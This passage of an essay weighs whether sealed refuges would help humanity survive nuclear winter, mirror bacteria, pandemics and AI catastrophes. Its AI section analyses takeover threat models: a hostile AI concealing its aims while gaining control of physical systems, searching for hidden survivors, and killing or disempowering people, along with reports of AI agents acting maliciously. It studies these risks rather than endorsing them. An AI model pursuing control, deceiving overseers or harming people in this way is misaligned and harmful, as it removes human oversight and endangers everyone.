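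The result also partly supports Beckstead. As Baum and Adams point out, a disaster that leaves China largely unharmed would almost certainly not end civilization, so it belongs in the underkill class. Nobody had to build an underground refuge, either. A sealed refuge would matter for a disease that spreads like Omicron and kills most of the people it infects.

### Nuclear winter and islands

Boyd and Wilson (2023), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, asked which island nations could feed themselves and keep an industrial society running. They reduced each country's food production by the losses a climate and crop model predicts for three amounts of soot. The worst case is 150 million tonnes of soot from an all-out war between NATO and Russia. In that case, the United States, Russia, China and France each lose more than 97% of their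 food calories.

Even then, five of the 38 island nations in the data still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Before peer review, Boyd and Wilson estimated that Australia could feed 85 million people on top of its own population, and New Zealand another four million. Peer review changed some of their numbers but not the main conclusions.

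Boyd and Wilson then compared the islands on 13 measures, including energy, manufacturing, political stability and defence. Australia came first and New Zealand second, but a closer study of New Zealand made them less confident. The country depends on imported fuel and machine parts, and without trade its farms might lack the means to harvest, process or move the food. They think it could revert to roughly eighteenth-century farming. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of what makes regions resilient, also identifies fuel and medicine as supplies that islands would run short of early. It favours large islands over small ones, which are more exposed to tsunamis and rising seas and have weaker economies.

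If these results are roughly right, a sealed refuge would add almost nothing to humanity's chance of surviving a nuclear winter, because tens of millions of people would survive in Australia alone. The risk would be to industry, which a hundred people underground could do little to preserve. Stocks of spare parts and a domestic fuel supply in New Zealand would probably help more. *Resilience Reconsidered* (Chan, Dal Prá and colleagues, 2025) finds that planning for recovery after nuclear war remains badly neglected, and calls for models of how food distribution and trade would hold up.

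The severity of nuclear winter is disputed. One estimate is that a war between the United States and Russia would produce about 30 million tonnes of soot, a fifth of the worst case. In Boyd and Wilson's 27-million-tonne scenario, the United States loses 59% of its calories. That would be a terrible famine, but far more people would survive than in the worst case. At lower estimates, a refuge would matter even less for preventing extinction.

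### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins in every known organism consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous and that nobody should create them.

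Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or break down mirror-image molecules. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria that could live on nutrients without a left- or right-handed form might therefore multiply in soil and water with little to stop them, and infect people, animals and plants.

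Uncontacted peoples are safe from a disease that needs human contact to spread, but wind, water and animals would bring mirror bacteria to them. Mirror bacteria would also meet Beckstead's requirement of a pathogen that travels through the environment, without crop-dusters or any intention to kill everyone. Submarine crews would survive at first, but they would have to surface into a contaminated world when their food ran out. Of the cases considered here, this is the best candidate for one that only people in prepared shelters would survive. It also counts against Beckstead's reply to Jebari, because his 2015 list includes artificial pandemics but nothing that spreads like this.

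The shelter could be fairly simple. Bacteria are large enough for ordinary high-efficiency filters to catch, and fans can keep the air pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so that air leaks outwards. Residents would also need to sterilize water and anything else they brought in, and decontaminate themselves at the entrance. In one proposal, the materials for such a shelter would cost about $10,000 a person. For 150 people that is $1.5 million, less than a hundredth of the lowest recent estimate for a purpose-built bunker, but it excludes labour and years of operation.

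Such a shelter would depend on the surface, but that hardly matters against this threat. The sun would still shine, so residents could grow crops in sealed greenhouses without the lamps that overheat an underground farm. They could also release waste heat directly into the air.

Leaving a refuge would be much harder with mirror bacteria than with cobalt-60, which decays on a known schedule, because the bacteria might stay in the soil indefinitely. Residents would have to live and farm behind filters until they found a way to control the bacteria outdoors, so this case belongs partly to Beckstead's class of lasting environmental damage. If shelters were cheap, however, a society could protect thousands or millions of people instead of a hundred, and that many people would have a far better chance of maintaining their filters and doing the research.

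### Who would live there

Participants at the 2022 SHELTER Weekend discussed whether similar shelters were worth building. Korhonen, who wrote up conclusions from the meeting, judged that reliable shelters were probably infeasible. According to a later account, none of the roughly 25 participants would have been willing to live in one.

People who already take the idea seriously should be the easiest to recruit, so their reluctance to join is weak evidence that a refuge would struggle to keep a continuous population. Submarine crews accept months of confinement for pay, but that doesn't show that families would accept years of it.

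Korhonen also warned that shelters for the rich could increase the risk of a catastrophe. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care to prevent a loss they expect to escape. If the owners of powerful companies or the leaders of nuclear states believed that they and their families would be safe, they would have less reason to avoid a disaster.

The strength of this objection depends on who gets a place. Vivos sells places to anyone who can pay, which is the arrangement Korhonen worried about. Jebari would choose residents by lot, so no politician or executive could count on being inside. Turchin and Green suggest crewing a converted submarine with people from rival powers, perhaps under the UN flag, which would also make it less useful to any one government planning a war. A public refuge for a hundred people chosen this way would give leaders little personal security, so it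 is unlikely to make them much more reckless. Cheap shelters for everyone are harder to judge, because they might make a whole country less careful but would also save many lives if prevention failed.

### Food and biosecurity instead

Instead of refuges, Beckstead prefers biosecurity, nuclear security, spreading useful skills and supplies, and testing ways to increase food production quickly. Turchin and Green agree with this order of priorities and call refuges "Plan B".

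The alternative to refuges is unusually well developed for a loss of sunlight. Baum and Tonn summarize a plan by Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce to keep everyone alive for at least five years without normal farming. People would eat mushrooms grown on dead trees and bacteria grown on natural gas. Denkenberger and Pearce calculated how quickly each food source could grow and concluded that feeding everyone was technically feasible in all but the most extreme catastrophes. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes later research on moving crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed and building simple greenhouses.

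In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Adin Richards calculates that feeding the whole US population on bacteria grown on natural gas would take about 16% of the country's annual gas production and 6% of its electricity. The new factories would cost $530 billion, or roughly $1,600 per resident. Richards warns that if the disaster came when stored food was at its lowest, the factories might not be ready in time.

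A plan like this could save hundreds of millions of people, compared with a hundred in a refuge, and most of the money would be spent only if the disaster happened. But it needs working gas fields, power grids and governments, and after a nuclear war some countries might have none of them. A refuge could keep some people alive if the plan failed. In a nuclear winter, though, Australia and a few other islands would probably serve the same purpose without any construction.

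Refuges are even less promising against asteroids. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 33 minutes. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* lists such deflection as an alternative to settling in space. Deflection works only if astronomers find the asteroid early enough. A refuge that takes decades to build has the same problem, because even several years of warning would not be enough time to build it.

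Biosecurity has no equivalent plan to protect everyone once a sufficiently infectious and deadly pathogen has spread. Stopping an outbreak early would make refuges unnecessary, as Baum and Adams note, and not building mirror bacteria would be cheaper than sheltering from them. But if those efforts failed, people might not be safe even on a distant island, and buildings with filtered air would have to exist already or be built very quickly.

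## Whether a refuge could help in an AI catastrophe

Neither the abstract of Baum and colleagues' paper nor Baum's summary for general readers mentions AI. In the abstract, they claim only that refuges could keep people alive through "many" global catastrophes. Baum and Tonn don't connect refuges with AI in their editorial either, although two other papers in the issue discuss preventing an AI catastrophe. Ćirković suggests that prevention may take a world government that can steer research away from danger. Brundage reviews the book *Superintelligence*, which recommends favouring safe AI technologies over dangerous ones.

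Beckstead considered AI only briefly, grouping runaway AI with alien invaders as hostile forces that "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He discounted refuges against self-replicating nanomachines and physics disasters for a different reason, which is that these would destroy everything. A hostile AI might leave most of the planet intact and still kill the people in a refuge, because it could look for them. A volunteer group that drew up plans for a refuge in 2022 promoted refuges only as a defence against "non-agentic" threats, those with no aims of their own.

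A hostile AI that hunts people is only one kind of AI catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which almost everyone dies according to who intended the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. For people in a refuge, the threats that remain afterwards matter more. An AI might take lasting control and seek people out, or it might be indifferent to them and make Earth uninhabitable. It might help someone cause a pandemic or nuclear war, with no hostile system left afterwards. The arrival of advanced AI might also set off fighting among people.

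### A threat that can search

An adversarial hazard is a threat that can look for survivors and adapt to their defences. Rock thick enough to stop fallout today will also stop it next year, but an adversary that fails to get in one way can try another, or broadcast false news that the danger has passed.

Baum and colleagues recommend secrecy to protect a refuge from other survivors, and hungry people on foot would have trouble finding a buried site. But an AI that had taken over government and company computers would have satellite images and construction records, and it could question the thousands of former residents that Jebari's rotation system would produce. The refuge's waste heat could also reveal its location.

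The longer a refuge has to hide from an adversary, the more likely it is to be found. If, for illustration, the adversary had a 5% chance of finding it each year, the refuge would have a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of staying hidden for thirty years and a 0.6% chance of staying hidden for a century. Sheltering from cobalt-60 is different because the isotope decays, so residents become safer the longer they wait.

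Extra refuges also help less against an AI adversary than against a natural disaster. If four refuges each have an independent 50% chance of surviving, at least one survives 94% of the time. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the adversary can find buried shelters, and that any method that finds one finds them all. The chance that at least one refuge survives is then 50%, however many there are.

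Distance has a similar weakness. A settlement on Mars would be safe from almost anything that happens on Earth's surface, but a radio signal takes less than half an hour to get there and a spacecraft takes months. An AI could attack the settlement's computers through its link with Earth. Years of launches would also make the settlement impossible to keep secret, and the AI could stop deliveries while the settlement still depended on them.

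### How hard it would be to kill everyone

An AI that could search might still fail to find everyone. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the policy research institute RAND, gave reasons to doubt that AI could kill everyone in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could do so with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

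They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, it could not target everybody or irradiate all the farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave far more than the few thousand survivors Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect or kill them too.

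Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But the team found that much more potent greenhouse gases, which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They therefore judged extinction very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

According to one analysis, an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it while concealing what it was doing, and keep running without human support. The last requirement matters most for refuges, because the AI would have to take further action to kill the remaining isolated groups after society had begun to collapse. If it still depended on human technicians, it would have to finish before its power and equipment failed, and a refuge with thirty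 years of food could probably outlast it.

This is the best argument for a refuge against a hostile AI, but it assumes the AI would be reckless enough to kill the people who maintain it. A more careful AI would wait until robots could do those people's work. Other researchers at RAND warn that a hostile AI might need only a software update to take control of millions of robots.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected more broadly that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only the three methods they studied. This objection is fair, though the Observatory didn't offer a fourth method to examine.

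Its second objection is stronger. An AI could take control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and then kill the remaining people by any means, over any length of time. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. The comparison is loose, since German troops had already overrun much of the Netherlands and meant to govern its people, but it shows why the number of people one attack could kill is a poor measure of the danger. Once most people had surrendered, the AI could also order them to search for everyone else.

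One reader replied that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied ways of causing extinction, not ways of taking control. Vermeer could be right that sudden extinction is very hard to cause, and the Observatory could also be right that extinction might slowly follow a takeover.

### An AI in lasting control

Even if Vermeer is right that some people would survive, a refuge also has to help civilization recover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three permanent catastrophes that AI could cause. In extinction, no humans remain. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild. In permanent disempowerment, people may be prosperous, but they permanently lose any real influence over the future.

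Sienicki and Sienicki define *Q* as the probability of avoiding all three outcomes after an AI-related catastrophe has occurred. If *p* is the probability of such a catastrophe, the total probability of a permanent loss is

*p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*,

where *r* is the probability of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over their decisions to machines. A refuge does nothing about *r*. It reduces the first term only if it raises *Q*, and keeping people alive isn't enough for that. Suppose a refuge raises the chance that someone survives an AI takeover from 10% to 60%. If the survivors are permanently powerless in every case, *Q* is zero with or without the refuge.

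Survivors would probably be powerless. Some forecasters expect an AI to leave remote communities alone because they pose no threat to it. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that these communities would be harmless only as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilization. But a refuge is meant to help its residents rebuild. That would take their descendants many centuries, and the AI would have to overlook or tolerate their fields, towns and radio signals the whole time.

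The refuge would therefore meet the survival condition at best, and its residents would be hiding indefinitely. The formula for a refuge's value multiplies by the chance of a recovery that depends on the refuge. That chance is close to zero here, so the value is too.

The main exception is an AI whose control doesn't last. If the AI broke down, or if people elsewhere defeated it after most of the population had died, the refuge's residents could come out and rebuild. But the planners would be betting that an AI able to defeat the rest of the world would later fail, and would fail before finding the refuge.

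Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but also cited recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

### An AI that is indifferent to people

An AI might also kill people without trying to. AISafety.info expects a superintelligence in control of the world to expand its industry very quickly, with no regard for the conditions people need. It might cover the land with power plants and data centres, overheat the planet, capture most of the sunlight or take Earth apart for raw materials.

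A deep refuge would protect people for some time, because heat spreads slowly through rock. A hotter surface might take a century or more to warm a cavern a hundred metres down, although warm groundwater could reach it sooner. The residents could live out their lives there, but their descendants would have nowhere to go. Beckstead calls this lasting environmental damage, and here it would keep getting worse. A refuge in space would last longer only if the AI's industry stayed on Earth.

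Whether an indifferent AI would do this depends on how much it would have to give up to spare people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

The post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason an AI might burn Earth's plants and animals for energy. Burning those on a square metre of land would release about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, a figure the author gave from memory. An AI could use that energy to expand sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range. But the AI would gain only ten days' worth of sunlight, and only once, so this would matter only to an AI in a great hurry. Redwood Research similarly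 allows that a very slight concern for people would not prevent mass deaths during an AI's expansion if a month's delay would lose the AI more than a millionth of what it valued.

A refuge makes little difference if the AI preserves Earth, since people outside can live too, or if it destroys Earth, since the refuge is destroyed as well. An AI unwilling to slow down for eight billion people might conceivably still protect a hundred who were already sealed in. They would then depend entirely on its goodwill, which Sienicki and Sienicki would count as disempowerment if it were permanent.

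Critch and Tsimerman describe a slower route to catastrophe in which nobody intends harm. Robots take over most work and political power, farmland becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, and people starve as pollution rises. A refuge with its own food supply could survive the end of farming, but the machines would still occupy the land its residents needed. There might also be no single event to prompt residents to seal the refuge.

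### A pandemic or nuclear war that AI helps cause

If AI helps cause a pandemic or nuclear winter and then plays no further part, the people in a refuge have the same chances of surviving and rebuilding as they would if the same disaster had happened without AI. The main effect of AI in these cases is to make the disaster more likely.

The value of a refuge rises in proportion to the risk, but it might still not be a good investment. On the earlier estimate for biological catastrophes and at the average construction cost, AI would have to multiply the risk more than a hundredfold before a refuge met Founders Pledge's bar.

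AI might also make pandemics deadlier. The combination of pathogens that Vermeer considered would move some pandemics from Beckstead's underkill class towards the sole-survivor case, where refuges are most valuable. But communities that isolated themselves in time might survive without a refuge if no AI remained to hunt them and the pathogen could not spread through the environment.

Brent and McKelvey concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that AI models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

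This case is sometimes hard to distinguish from a hostile takeover. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, countries give automated weapons fixed rules for retaliation, and the weapons keep fighting as the countries' populations die. Such weapons could attack a refuge even if no AI had tried to take over the world. Residents with enough food could wait for the weapons to stop working if nobody was left to supply and repair them, but waiting would not help if automated factories kept replacing them.

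### War and disorder around the arrival of advanced AI

The best-known remark about bunkers and AI comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2023, when he was its chief scientist, he reportedly told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

The remark in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) comes from excerpts that *The Atlantic* published from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In the part of the *Atlantic* text reproduced on Slashdot, Hao attributes the exchange to a researcher who attended the meeting, so the wording depends on an attendee's memory. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI responded to *Fortune*'s request for comment.

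According to Hao, the bunker was meant to protect the scientists who built AGI, because governments would badly want such a powerful technology. Sutskever added that entering the bunker would be optional. He was worried about what other people might do, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests he expected a bunker to stop a hostile AGI.

A bunker might protect a company's staff from riots or a short war. It would be much less useful against a government that wanted the company's scientists, because their presence would make the bunker a target. A government would have less reason to target ordinary refuge residents, who would have little that it wanted.

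Recovery would rarely depend on either group. If a struggle over AI left most people alive, they would not need a refuge to restart civilization. If it led to nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, as it does in Critch and Tsimerman's story of robotics companies fighting governments, a refuge would help about as much as in any other disaster of that kind. If a hostile AI won, the residents would survive the war but emerge under its control.

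Korhonen's worry about moral hazard applies strongly to a bunker reserved for AI developers, because they decide whether to release the technology.
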